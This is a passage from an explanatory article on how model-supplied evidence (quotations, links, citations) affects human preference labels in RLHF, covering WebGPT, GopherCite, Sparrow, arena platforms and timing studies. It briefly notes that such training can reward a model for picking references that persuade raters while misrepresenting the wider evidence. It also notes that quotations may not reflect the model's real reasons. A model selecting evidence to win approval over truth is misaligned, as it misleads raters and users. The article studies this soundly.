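# How evidence supplied by a model affects human preference judgements of its answers

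## Why show raters the model's own evidence?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good output. For example, no equation scores an explanation of why the sky is blue, but most people who read two explanations can say which they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to several fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control, and counts it among the important tools for deploying recent systems. The people who choose between outputs are called raters (some papers say labelers, annotators or contractors). A preference label is a rater's record that one of two answers to a question is better, or that the two are equal.

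Choosing between answers is harder when they are full of facts, because a rater who does not know the subject may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confidently stated mistake. Two groups addressed this in much the same way, by making the model show its evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations to go with each answer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. Both groups asked raters to compare answers with the evidence in view, and trained on the resulting labels.

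### The training loop

RLHF has four steps. First, developers sample at least two answers to a question from the model, or from several versions of it. Raters then compare the answers in pairs and give each pair a preference label. The developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer. Finally, they optimise the answering model's output against that score, usually with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Alternatively, they can leave the model as it is, sample n answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n), which avoids further training.

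The developers can then sample from the improved system and repeat the process. Menick and colleagues ran four rounds with short factual questions and two more with questions that need a longer explanation.

The method was used to judge behaviour before it was used to judge text or answers to factual questions. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the rater watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applies the method to a model that summarises Reddit posts. The rater can judge a summary using only the post on the screen, but a question about the world comes with no text to check the answer against.

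According to Lambert, a core intuition behind collecting comparisons instead of human-written answers is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, which matters a great deal for factual questions because sometimes both answers are wrong.

To get from choices to scores, the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength p, and suppose that a rater prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Now write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The rule becomes:

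P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that raters will choose A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the rule predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

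Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more likely. For each label, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Nakano and colleagues treat a tie as half a vote for each answer.

This rule does not take into account whether an answer is true. Suppose that one answer in a pair is true and the other false. If raters cannot tell which is which and nothing else separates the answers, they split evenly, and the best-fitting gap is zero. If 60% of them pick the true answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points; if 80% do, it is about 1.4. (The percentages are invented for illustration, but the conversion is exact.) So anything that helps raters recognise the true answer makes the reward model favour it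 more strongly.

In practice, something else usually distinguishes the answers. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the things known to bias preference data, and a rater who cannot judge the facts still has to choose on some basis. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* includes a correction for rater error, which assumes that people slip at some constant rate however large the gap between two options. This accounts for random slips, but it does not help when most raters lack the same knowledge and make the same mistake.

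### Why facts are hard to compare

Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the response, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Lambert describes how developers use such checks to build preference pairs automatically. Most questions about history, health or art cannot be checked this way.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's dialogue model of the same name, includes an example of an error that a rater can easily miss. Asked about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, the model drafted a warm reply that said she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. The claim is fluent, on topic and plausible, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. To catch the error, a rater must know both sets of dates or be suspicious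 enough to look them up.

Nakano and colleagues say that checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and that claims can be technical, subjective or vague. Their own raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot, so the team did not directly test its suspicion that its system invented fewer facts than plain GPT-3 on long questions.

### "Is it true?" and "does this passage support it?"

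When raters can see the evidence, developers can ask them a narrower question. Nakano and colleagues asked raters whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge, and did not require them to do independent research. Menick and colleagues told raters to call an answer supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true. They asked separately whether the answer was plausible, meaning a sensible, on-topic reply regardless of its evidence.

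Three of GopherCite's answers show how this works:

- Asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, the model answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats, according to which people domesticated them from the wild bezoar ibex in western Asia. A rater who knows nothing about goats can pass this one.
- Asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave a precise day in March 1977 and quoted verses that contain no date. The answer is plausible and unsupported, and again the rater needs no knowledge of rugby to see it.
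- Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quoted page contains exactly that statement, so raters marked the answer as supported, but it explains nothing and they marked it as implausible.

Raters can judge whether evidence supports an answer more easily than whether the answer is true, but a supported answer may be false and a true one may be unsupported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Raters marked this false answer as plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues compared the two judgements on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their evidence found 59.3% of them both plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the evidence, using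 the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.2% as both truthful and informative.

That gap is much wider than we should expect on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately tricky. The raters' comments also suggest that they could see some of the supported claims were not literally true, and that the instructions had not prepared them for slogans and fiction. Clearer instructions might therefore close part of the gap, but not all of it, because a source can be wrong.

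Many true claims have no passage to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Nobody has written this down, so establishing it from sources would mean listing the occupations of every president. Similarly, if no page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, a model that must quote a source can support only the false answer, by quoting the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings".

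Judging whether an answer is "supported" still partly involves judging whether it is true. Under GopherCite's instructions, a rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it as unsupported, regardless of the quotation. Two careful raters could therefore both follow the instructions and give different verdicts on the same passage, because one knew more.

Thoppilan and colleagues note that grounding an answer in a known source lets people judge it by how reliable the source is and how faithfully the answer reproduces it, though it does not guarantee accuracy. A rater who is shown a quotation from the source can largely check the answer's faithfulness. To judge the source's reliability, the rater has a title or web domain, and usually no other sources to compare it with.

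### A link, a quotation, or several

How much work remains for the rater depends on the form of the evidence. LaMDA gives a bare link. After the draft about Miró, the system ran searches, dropped the claim that it could not find in the results, and replied that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture, with the address of a gallery page underneath. The search had returned the very sentence about flower arrangement, but the reply contained only the address. To check it, a person has to open the page, find the relevant passage and then decide whether it bears out the claim. Links were also often missing: Thoppilan and colleagues found one on 65% of the responses that needed a source. (They trained LaMDA on yes/no ratings and on replies that people had corrected, not on preference labels, so it illustrates a form of evidence and not RLHF.)

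GopherCite finds the evidence for the rater. It presents each answer with one passage and the title of the source document, and the software can restrict the model's output so that the passage must match the source exactly. The rater therefore doesn't have to check whether the quotation is genuine, only whether it establishes the whole answer. Menick and colleagues argue that this check is quicker and more specific than following a link to an entire page. That seems likely, but the time and effort involved need to be measured. A single passage also cannot support an argument that rests on several facts. Both the rater and the reward model receive the chosen passage without the rest of the document, so they judge the answer from the same material.

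WebGPT's answers are longer, often a full paragraph, and come with several numbered quotations. While browsing, the model can issue a command to quote from the current page, and the system stores the quotation with the page's title and domain if the text occurs there. The model then writes its answer from the stored quotations and puts their numbers after the sentences that rely on them. One published sample, about why some words count as "bad", has five references from three websites, but the text cites only two of the references. Its opening sentence, about what everyone learns as a child, has no citation.

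A rater of such an answer has to match each claim to its extract, notice which claims have none, decide whether those are common knowledge, and judge each website. This takes more reading than GopherCite requires, but the rater can see which part of the answer is weak, which a single quotation under a long paragraph would leave unclear.

### What references are supposed to achieve

Nakano and colleagues argue for references in a short passage near the end of their paper, and credit the suggestion to Metzler and colleagues. They claim three benefits and give reasons for each, but the passage reports no experiment comparing raters who saw references with raters who did not.

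One reason to show raters the model's evidence is to get more accurate feedback. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging an arbitrary claim is very hard and judging how well a set of sources supports it is much easier, so raters will make fewer mistakes. This reasoning holds for mistakes about whether the sources support the claim. It applies to mistakes about whether the claim is true only to the extent that the sources are correct and fairly selected, and the model selects them. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the wider evidence.

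Another reason is to get less noisy feedback. It is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against sources than for checking it against the world, and raters who follow the same procedure should agree more often. That would make each label more informative, which matters when people have to produce thousands of them (the project collected about 21,500 comparisons). But raters can agree and still be wrong, as they would if they all accepted the Red Bull slogan. A proper test would therefore show the same pairs of answers to raters with and without the references, and compare their labels with each other and with a trusted judgement of the facts.

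The remaining benefit is transparency, which helps people outside the training process as well as raters. Anyone can inspect the searches and pages behind a WebGPT answer, and users can follow the sources afterwards. This is the least disputable of the three benefits, provided it means only that the record shows what the model looked at, not why it gave its answer. Menick and colleagues say of their own system that nothing in the method guarantees that a quotation reflects the reason the model made the claim.

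## How do raters compare two answers that come with evidence?

Nakano and colleagues wanted to make comparisons as unambiguous as they could, since every ambiguity adds noise to the labels. They broke the task into seven steps, and WebGPT's raters gave a verdict on the answers as wholes only at the end:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the comparison.
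2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on separate points: the amount of unsupported and irrelevant information, the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and coherence.
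7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The comparisons in the last two steps use a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". For the overall rating, Nakano and colleagues encouraged raters to use their own judgement but to consider the following, roughly in this order:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
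2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains (this can move up the list in extreme cases)

An answer could lose to a less complete one because of a single unsupported claim, though common knowledge counted as supported. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

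### One comparison, step by step

In an invented example, two answers respond to the question "Why does bread go stale?" Answer A is pleasant to read, while Answer B is stiff and makes its main point twice.

| Answer | Claim | Reference | Rater's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | As a loaf ages, its starch forms crystals, which makes the crumb firm | University food-science page | Supported |
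| A | This happens even in a sealed bag, so the loaf is not just drying out | Same page | Supported |
| A | Keeping the loaf in the fridge slows this down | None | Unsupported |
| B | As a loaf ages, its starch forms crystals, which makes the crumb firm | University food-science page | Supported |
| B | Freezing the loaf almost stops the process | Flour company's baking guide | Supported |

The question makes sense, so the rater does not flag it (step 1). The rater reads A with its extracts (step 2), rates the university page as trustworthy (step 3), and marks the first two claims as supported and relevant. The claim about the fridge has no reference, and the rater decides that it isn't common knowledge and marks it as unsupported (step 4). Both of B's claims match their extracts, and the rater sees no reason to distrust a flour company about freezing bread (step 5).

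In step 6 the rater chooses "B better" for unsupported information, "Equally good" for irrelevant information, "B better" for usefulness and "A much better" for coherence. The overall rating in step 7 is "B better" because both answers deal with the core question and unsupported information has the highest priority.

The claim about the fridge is false, because starch crystallises faster at fridge temperature, but the rater did not need to know that. A true claim without a reference would have counted against A just as much. The result depends heavily on what the rater takes to be common knowledge. Many people keep bread in the fridge because they believe it lasts longer there. A rater who shares this belief might accept the claim without a reference, and A could then easily win because it is better written.

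For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required raters to complete the whole procedure on only 10% of comparisons. On the rest, raters only had to give the overall rating. Towards the end, the team dropped the flags for bad questions, which they thought raters were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence on every comparison. So the rater behind a typical WebGPT label had the detailed procedure available but may not have marked each claim.

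Training used only the overall rating, with "much better" and "better" merged. In the bread example, the reward model would learn that B was rated better than A, but not that the claim about the fridge was the reason.

### Comparing answers without references

Nakano and colleagues used a very different procedure to compare WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the team removed the citations and references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These raters compared the answers on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. The team warned them about subtle errors and fabrications, and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious to them and not to open any links in the answers.

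This comparison shows how much references change the rater's task. Without them, the rater has to find evidence as well as judge it, and two raters may find different pages. The comparison isn't a controlled test of references, though, because the raters, the instructions and the competing answers also changed. Nakano and colleagues preferred their detailed procedure, partly because minimal instructions make it harder to know why a rater chose an answer.

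### GopherCite: two boxes to tick and a choice

GopherCite's raters had a shorter task. They saw each answer in a blue box, like a chat message, next to a grey box containing the page title and the quotation. Menick and colleagues left out the web address because they wanted raters to assess the evidence in isolation. They also required raters to use only the information in the app, without a search engine, whereas Nakano and colleagues had made research optional.

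The instructions described the model as "untrustworthy" and warned that an answer could be anything from perfectly correct to a deliberate lie. But they also said that the evidence was always a genuine quotation from Wikipedia, and that raters should assume Wikipedia was always correct. In an almost perfect example from the instructions, the model is asked for the angle of the earth's tilt, answers 23.4°, and quotes a sentence from Wikipedia with the same figure.

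Raters who assume that the source is correct do not need WebGPT's third step, and mostly compare the answer with the quotation. This simplification is tolerable for Wikipedia, but much harder to defend for the ordinary web pages that GopherCite also quotes.

Raters ticked one box if the answer was plausible and another if the quotation supported the whole answer. They had to trust Wikipedia, but they also had to leave the second box empty if they knew that the answer was false. These instructions conflict when an answer repeats a sentence from Wikipedia that the rater knows is wrong.

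The boxes affect the preference label because raters had to prefer an answer if it was the only one of the two to earn both ticks. If two plausible answers both match their quotations but one is false, raters who know this must therefore choose the other, but the rest can choose either.

This rule is also stricter than WebGPT's order of priority. If it applied to the bread answers, A would fail because its evidence does not cover the claim about the fridge, and B would have to win however badly it was written. A WebGPT rater could decide that the unsupported claim was too minor to matter.

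When the boxes did not decide between two answers, raters could favour the more helpful answer, the one that needed less reading, or the one in more natural English. Menick and colleagues give shorter evidence as an example of less reading. Preferring shorter evidence is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but it also counts against a quotation that is longer because it includes an important qualification.

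Raters were asked to look for a reason to prefer one answer, but they could instead say that both were good and nearly identical, that both were bad and nearly identical, or that they were unsure. They then had to explain their choice in at least seven words.

### Sparrow: evidence in a conversation

Some replies in a conversation need evidence, such as the answer to a question about the radius of the Earth, but a reply to "How are you?" doesn't. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues had to allow for this when they trained Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that can search the web before it replies (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

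Sparrow's raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible next messages. The conversation then continued from the chosen message. To teach the system when to search, the team usually offered raters four replies, two written using a search result and two without. The choice reflected both which reply was best and whether the evidence was worth having.

Before seeing any replies, raters say whether the system should search the internet. They then answer questions about each reply before choosing one. If a reply comes with evidence, they say whether it is plausible and whether the evidence supports it, much as in GopherCite. If it has no evidence, they say whether it is plausible and guess whether facts from the internet could support it, since they have nothing to check it against.

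Sparrow's evidence is rougher than GopherCite's. GopherCite writes an answer and then selects a quotation to support it. For Sparrow, software cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page, around the search engine's snippet, and the model writes its reply with that fragment in its input. The rater sees the same fragment beside the reply, with the page title. The fragment can break off mid-sentence and include material unrelated to the question.

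In one published sample, a user asks for the average house price in the USA, and Sparrow answers $428,700, as of the first quarter of 2022. The evidence fragment gives this figure as the "average home price" in one sentence and as the median sales price in the next. The mean and median of house prices can be far apart. A rater who looks for the number will find it at once and tick "supported", but a more careful rater may wonder which of the two it is, and the fragment does not resolve this.

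When Glaese and colleagues evaluated a model, they showed raters its reply alongside replies from two simpler systems, one that always searched and one that never did. They were concerned that raters who saw only two replies, as in the two-answer designs, might get into the habit of choosing the one with evidence, or the one without, instead of reading both carefully.

### Who gets to be a rater

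All three projects screened their raters. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, through two companies. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the team checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones, to monitor how often raters agreed with them and with one another. They paid by the hour, which gave raters less reason to rush than paying per comparison would have. The five most productive contractors supplied about half of the project's data, which included both comparisons and examples of people answering questions with the browser. The habits of a few people could therefore have had a large effect on WebGPT.

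Menick and colleagues recruited raters from a crowdsourcing platform, accepting only people in the UK with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. From these they selected a pool of "super raters". In the first round, the researchers and 100 candidates rated the same 20 comparisons. Candidates qualified if they agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties, on whether answers were plausible, whether they were supported, and which was better. Only 24 qualified. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113, and all of GopherCite's training data came from these people.

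With only 20 comparisons, someone can reach the 85% threshold by luck. If none are ties, the threshold is 17 matches. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 75% of comparisons in the long run has a little over a one in five chance of reaching it, although the other two thresholds make a lucky pass less likely.

The more important limitation is that the test measures agreement with the researchers. It should remove people who are careless or have misunderstood the task. But if the researchers tend to overlook some kind of misleading quotation, raters who overlook it too are more likely to pass. Selecting raters this way also partly explains the high agreement within the pool.

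For some evaluations, Menick and colleagues used a wider group of new raters instead of the super raters. Before each task, raters in both groups judged four easy examples and then saw the correct answers with an explanation. The team discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. Three super raters or six people from the wider group judged each evaluation example, and the team used the majority judgement. A tie on whether an answer was both plausible and supported counted as a failure.

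Sparrow's raters met the same requirements for location, language and education. They practised on five to ten tasks that came with explanations of the researchers' answers. Glaese and colleagues kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks, but still report that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether evidence supported a statement.

### When the person who asks also votes

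The raters in these projects mostly judged answers to other people's questions. On two newer platforms, people vote on answers to their own questions. Both were built to study and rank models rather than to train a particular system, but their votes have the same form as preference labels.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a platform for questions about scientific literature. When a researcher asks a question, the software searches a large collection of papers and selects the 30 most relevant extracts and abstracts. It gives the same 30 to two randomly chosen models, and each writes an answer with citations. The researcher votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad", and can add a written reason.

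SciArena gives both models the same papers, so their answers can differ only in which papers they use and how they interpret them. In WebGPT's comparisons, each answer came with its own references, so a preference could reflect better searching as well as better writing. If SciArena's search misses the most important paper, both answers will probably miss it too, and a vote between them won't reveal the omission.

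Zhao and colleagues also try to make the answers look alike. They ask for plain text, and a second model then removes any remaining formatting and moves every citation to the end of its sentence or clause. This should reduce the influence of style, but it may also make checking harder, because a citation at the end of a sentence with two claims doesn't show which one it supports.

SciArena's first 102 voters were PhD and other graduate students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. They could recognise some errors from their own knowledge, which most of WebGPT's raters could not do with a random question from Reddit. The citations also let them check a claim against the cited paper. But SciArena has no equivalent of the "supported" box, so a vote does not record whether the researcher checked anything.

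The platform is now open to the public, and Zhao and colleagues filter out voters whose choices look anomalous. The filter compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same kind of comparison and flags people whose pattern is too unlikely. This can catch people trying to manipulate the ranking, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary-looking vote came from an expert or from someone who read the citations.

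In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let anyone vote from the start. Visitors accept the terms of service, without logging in, and put any question to two anonymous models that can search the web. The answers appear side by side, with clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of links. Visitors can ask follow-up questions and vote at any point for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Some companies' models have a recognisable way of citing, so the platform randomly shows citations in either the company's own style or a standard one.

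These voters can check more than GopherCite's raters were allowed to. They can open the whole page, read the text around the relevant passage, and notice if the site is unreliable. They can also vote without opening anything. Miroyan and colleagues argue that the person who asked is the right judge because only they know what they wanted. That is a good argument for trusting their judgement of usefulness, but a much weaker one for trusting their judgement of facts, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

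Search Arena collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks from a community of 11,650 users, or about one vote per user. WebGPT's researchers could check a contractor's work and correct misunderstandings over hundreds of comparisons, but a Search Arena user who votes once gets no training or feedback.

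## Does the evidence save raters time and effort?

To check a factual claim, a rater has to find a source, locate the relevant passage, read it, and decide whether it establishes the claim. A model that supplies evidence can do the first two steps, and a short extract leaves less to read, but the rater still has to decide whether the extract establishes the claim.

A bare link like LaMDA's saves raters the search, but they must still look through the whole page. A short quotation removes that work too, but hides the surrounding text. If a quotation began with "she" or "the treaty", GopherCite's raters had only the page title to help them work out who or what it meant. A highlighted span inside the full document avoids this problem, because raters can read the highlighted sentence first and then the surrounding sentences if anything is unclear. But the highlight saves no effort when raters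 want to check whether the document says something different further down, because they must still read all of it.

The wording of an answer also affects how much work raters have to do. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) places systems on a scale from those that quote their sources to those that write freely, and uses human evaluation of seven systems to study the trade-off between the quality of the text and how easily people can verify it. Raters can check a copied sentence by matching the words to the source, but when an answer simplifies a medical text or combines facts from two sources, they have to follow the reasoning themselves, even if the relevant passages are highlighted.

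Whether evidence saves time depends on what the rater would do without it. Reading five supplied quotations takes less work than searching the web for every claim, but more than reading two answers without evidence and picking the one that sounds right. Even when evidence makes a comparison take longer, it can be worthwhile if it produces a better label.

### Ten minutes per comparison

Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's contractors took about 10 minutes on average to compare two answers with the references in view. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would take almost 3,600 hours. The same contractors took about 15 minutes to produce a demonstration, which meant searching the web for an answer and writing it up with references.

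Judging two finished answers took about two-thirds as long as researching and writing one. That is a modest saving for a method that relies on answers being much easier to judge than to write, especially since the model had already done the searching.

The average does not show how raters spent the 10 minutes, and it combines comparisons that required the full procedure with the majority that did not. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged the conventional wisdom that labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable, but saw no straightforward way to break this task into much simpler parts.

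The researchers also surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks and asked whether they had found any shortcuts. The published results cover only the rating questions, where most respondents said they enjoyed the work and a significant minority found it repetitive. The answers about shortcuts would be useful because they could show whether contractors had found a quicker way to match claims with extracts or had stopped matching them.

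We cannot work out from the 10 minutes how much time the references saved, because nobody did the same comparisons without them. Raters had a search engine instead of references in the separate comparison with Reddit answers, but Nakano and colleagues do not say how long it took. Menick and colleagues claim that quotations make checking quicker, but they do not give a timing.

### Four timed experiments

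Other researchers have timed people as they checked claims with different amounts of help. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), Fan, Piktus and colleagues gave people background information before asking them whether a public claim was true. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues highlighted the part of a passage that a model had used to answer a question. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues linked the numbers in a text to the table they came from. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compares citations of whole documents with citations of short extracts.

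| Study | What people judged | Help compared | Time | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Whether five answers were correct, given a passage | Passage alone, then with a highlight | 322 s to about 301 s | 7% |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | The same | Passage alone, then with a highlight and explanatory notes | 322 s to about 286 s | 11% |
| *Attribute First, then Generate* | Whether citations supported an answer | Whole documents or extracts | 59 s to 35 s | 41% |
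| *Attribute First, then Generate* | Whether citations supported a summary | Whole documents or extracts | 47 s to 22 s | 53% |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Whether a summary matched a table | No links or links to table cells | 2.50 min to 1.98 min | 21% |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a public claim was true | Search bar alone, then with a brief | 8.8 min to about 7 min | About 20% |

In all four experiments, people verified one answer, text or claim at a time. No experiment timed a choice between two answers, so the results apply only to the checking involved in producing a preference label.

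### Finding the right sentence

Eisenstein and colleagues used questions about a passage that the rater already had, so nobody needed to find a source. Their system picks out a short part of the passage, called a rationale, that should be enough to answer the question. But sentences taken out of context are often hard to understand, so the system adds notes in square brackets, called markup. For example, if the question is who revived Eshmun, a figure from Phoenician myth, the system might select a sentence that mentions only "the grieving goddess" and add her name, so that it reads "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".

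To train it, they first prompted a large language model, PaLM, to write the notes, select a supporting sentence and answer the question. They kept the examples in which PaLM's answer roughly matched the known one, both with the whole passage and with only the selected text. They then trained a smaller model on these examples to write the notes before seeing the question, select a rationale, and answer from the rationale without access to the rest of the passage.

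This last restriction is why the researchers call the smaller model an honest student. GopherCite writes an answer and then chooses a quotation to go with it, but the student can use the passage only through the text it shows the reader. The student might still rely on facts it memorised during earlier training. To test this, the researchers changed names in the passages and the known answers, for example from Winston Churchill to Patti Smith. Scores for overlap with the correct answers fell by only 3 to 4 points, which suggests the student relied mainly on the passage.

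The restriction can make the answers worse. On QuoRef, whose questions require keeping track of who or what a passage is referring to, a model with the whole passage gave exactly the right answer 80.4% of the time. The student did so 68.2% of the time with the notes and 51.9% without them. On SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains the answer, the student scored about one percentage point lower than the model with the whole passage, with or without the notes. An easily checked answer may therefore be less accurate than one that draws on the whole document, particularly if the relevant facts are scattered.

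A rationale can also fail to establish the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used another model to judge whether each rationale implied the student's answer, and found that it did for 81% of SQuAD questions and 64% of QuoRef questions. In one failure, the question was which country the musician Rakoto Frah's troupe had won a gold medal in. The selected sentence described the troupe's win against competitors from a variety of countries but did not include where it happened. A rater can see almost at once that this sentence is not enough, but still has to go back to the passage to check the answer, so the highlight saves little time.

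For the timed experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues chose 470 QuoRef questions that three versions of their system had answered identically. One version read the whole passage, one selected a rationale, and one selected a rationale and also wrote notes. Half of the answers were correct. Raters saw the question, the passage and the answer, and judged whether the answer was correct according to the passage. One group saw the plain passage, a second saw it with the rationale highlighted, and a third saw both the highlighting and the notes. Because all three groups judged the same answers, differences in answer quality could not explain differences between the groups.

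The researchers collected 18 ratings per question in each condition, or 8,460 per condition. Each task contained five questions, and each rater could complete up to six tasks, all in the same condition. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in speed between raters and for the possibility that raters sped up with practice.

Raters with the plain passage took a median of 322 seconds per task. The highlight saved an estimated 21.2 seconds, and the highlight with notes saved an estimated 36.2. Both savings were statistically significant, but they were only about 4 and 7 seconds of the roughly 64 spent on each answer. The additional saving from the notes was not significant (p ≈ 0.13).

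The notes also give the rater more to read. For an average QuoRef passage of about 490 tokens (words or parts of words), the system wrote about 32 notes of about five tokens each, or roughly 170 tokens in total.

Raters were also more accurate with help. The highlight raised the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.24, and the highlight with notes raised it by 0.16. If raters with the plain passage were right 80% of the time (an invented figure), the highlight would raise their accuracy to nearly 84%, and the highlight with notes would raise it to a little over 82%. Again, the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant.

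The highlight probably made checking easier, because raters made fewer mistakes as well as working faster. If they had sped up by checking less carefully, we would expect more mistakes, especially as half of the answers were wrong. But the published effect is an average over correct and wrong answers, so highlights may have helped raters to confirm correct answers but helped less, or even misled them, when the answer was wrong.

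The savings were much larger in *Attribute First, then Generate*, which compared highlighted extracts with whole documents. Its system selects extracts from several documents before writing, groups them, and composes each sentence from one group, so every sentence comes with the extracts it was based on. The comparison system, ALCE, cites one or more entire documents. Six people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence. The documents appeared in the rating software, so the times do not include opening links.

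With extracts, checking took about 40% less time for answers to questions and about 50% less for summaries of news articles. The cited text shrank far more. For answers, it fell from an average of about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 48, a factor of 45. For summaries, it fell by a factor of about 11, although the percentage of time saved was greater than for answers. If people had read everything a citation pointed to, the time should have fallen roughly in line with the amount of text. They probably skimmed the long documents for matching words, and much of the time they still needed with extracts probably went on comparing the sentence with the evidence and making a decision.

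The size of this saving is uncertain. The two systems wrote different answers and summaries, and one system's sentences may have been easier to check. Raters were also paid $2 for each item with whole documents and $1 for each item with extracts, to reflect the expected work. The researchers topped up the payment when an item took more than 5% longer than expected, but raters may still have felt that they should finish the lower-paid items sooner.

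The extracts sometimes left out something that the rater needed. One summary sentence named Obama, but its extract mentioned only "the president". Raters judged 79.9% of sentences in the summaries to be fully supported, compared with 89.3% when ALCE cited whole documents. About 42% of the sentences that failed were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the extract or the one next to it. A rater who is asked only about the extract can reject such a sentence quickly, but a reader who wants to know whether it is right has to open the document, and the recorded times may not include that work.

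For answers, 94.4% of sentences were fully supported with extracts, against 87.6% with whole documents. These percentages measure the systems' citations, not the raters' accuracy. The experiment had no independent record of which sentences were supported, so it cannot show whether the faster verdicts were as reliable.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did have such a record. They generated five summaries of basketball games from tables of statistics, checked them by hand, and made three faulty versions of each by replacing one number with a slightly different one from elsewhere in the table. Sixty people each judged four summaries. In two of these, moving the cursor over a number showed which cell of the table it came from, and the other two were plain text. A bonus for each correct verdict gave people a reason to check properly.

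The links cut the average time by about a fifth but made no difference to how often people found the errors. One participant said that without them "it just took longer to find each piece of data". This is what we would expect if the links only saved people from searching the table. Participants also found the task 14% easier and felt 5% more confident in their verdicts. The extra confidence is slightly worrying, since they were no more likely to be right.

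However, the sample was small. Sixty people gave four verdicts each, about 120 with links and 120 without, so the study could easily have missed a difference in accuracy of five or even ten percentage points. The links were also unusually trustworthy. More than 99% of those the researchers checked in a separate set of summaries pointed to the right cell. Even in the faulty summaries, the link showed where the wrong number had come from, so anyone who looked could see the error. A quotation that a model has chosen to support a false answer would be less helpful.

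### Easier checking or less checking?

In those three experiments, people had the source material in front of them. Fan and colleagues studied the longer task of checking a claim against the open web. They used real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, such as that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has nearly 80% of its decisions overturned. Participants had to decide whether each claim was true, false or in between, and explain why in at least 20 words. All of them had a search bar that excluded fact-checking sites, and some also received a brief to read first.

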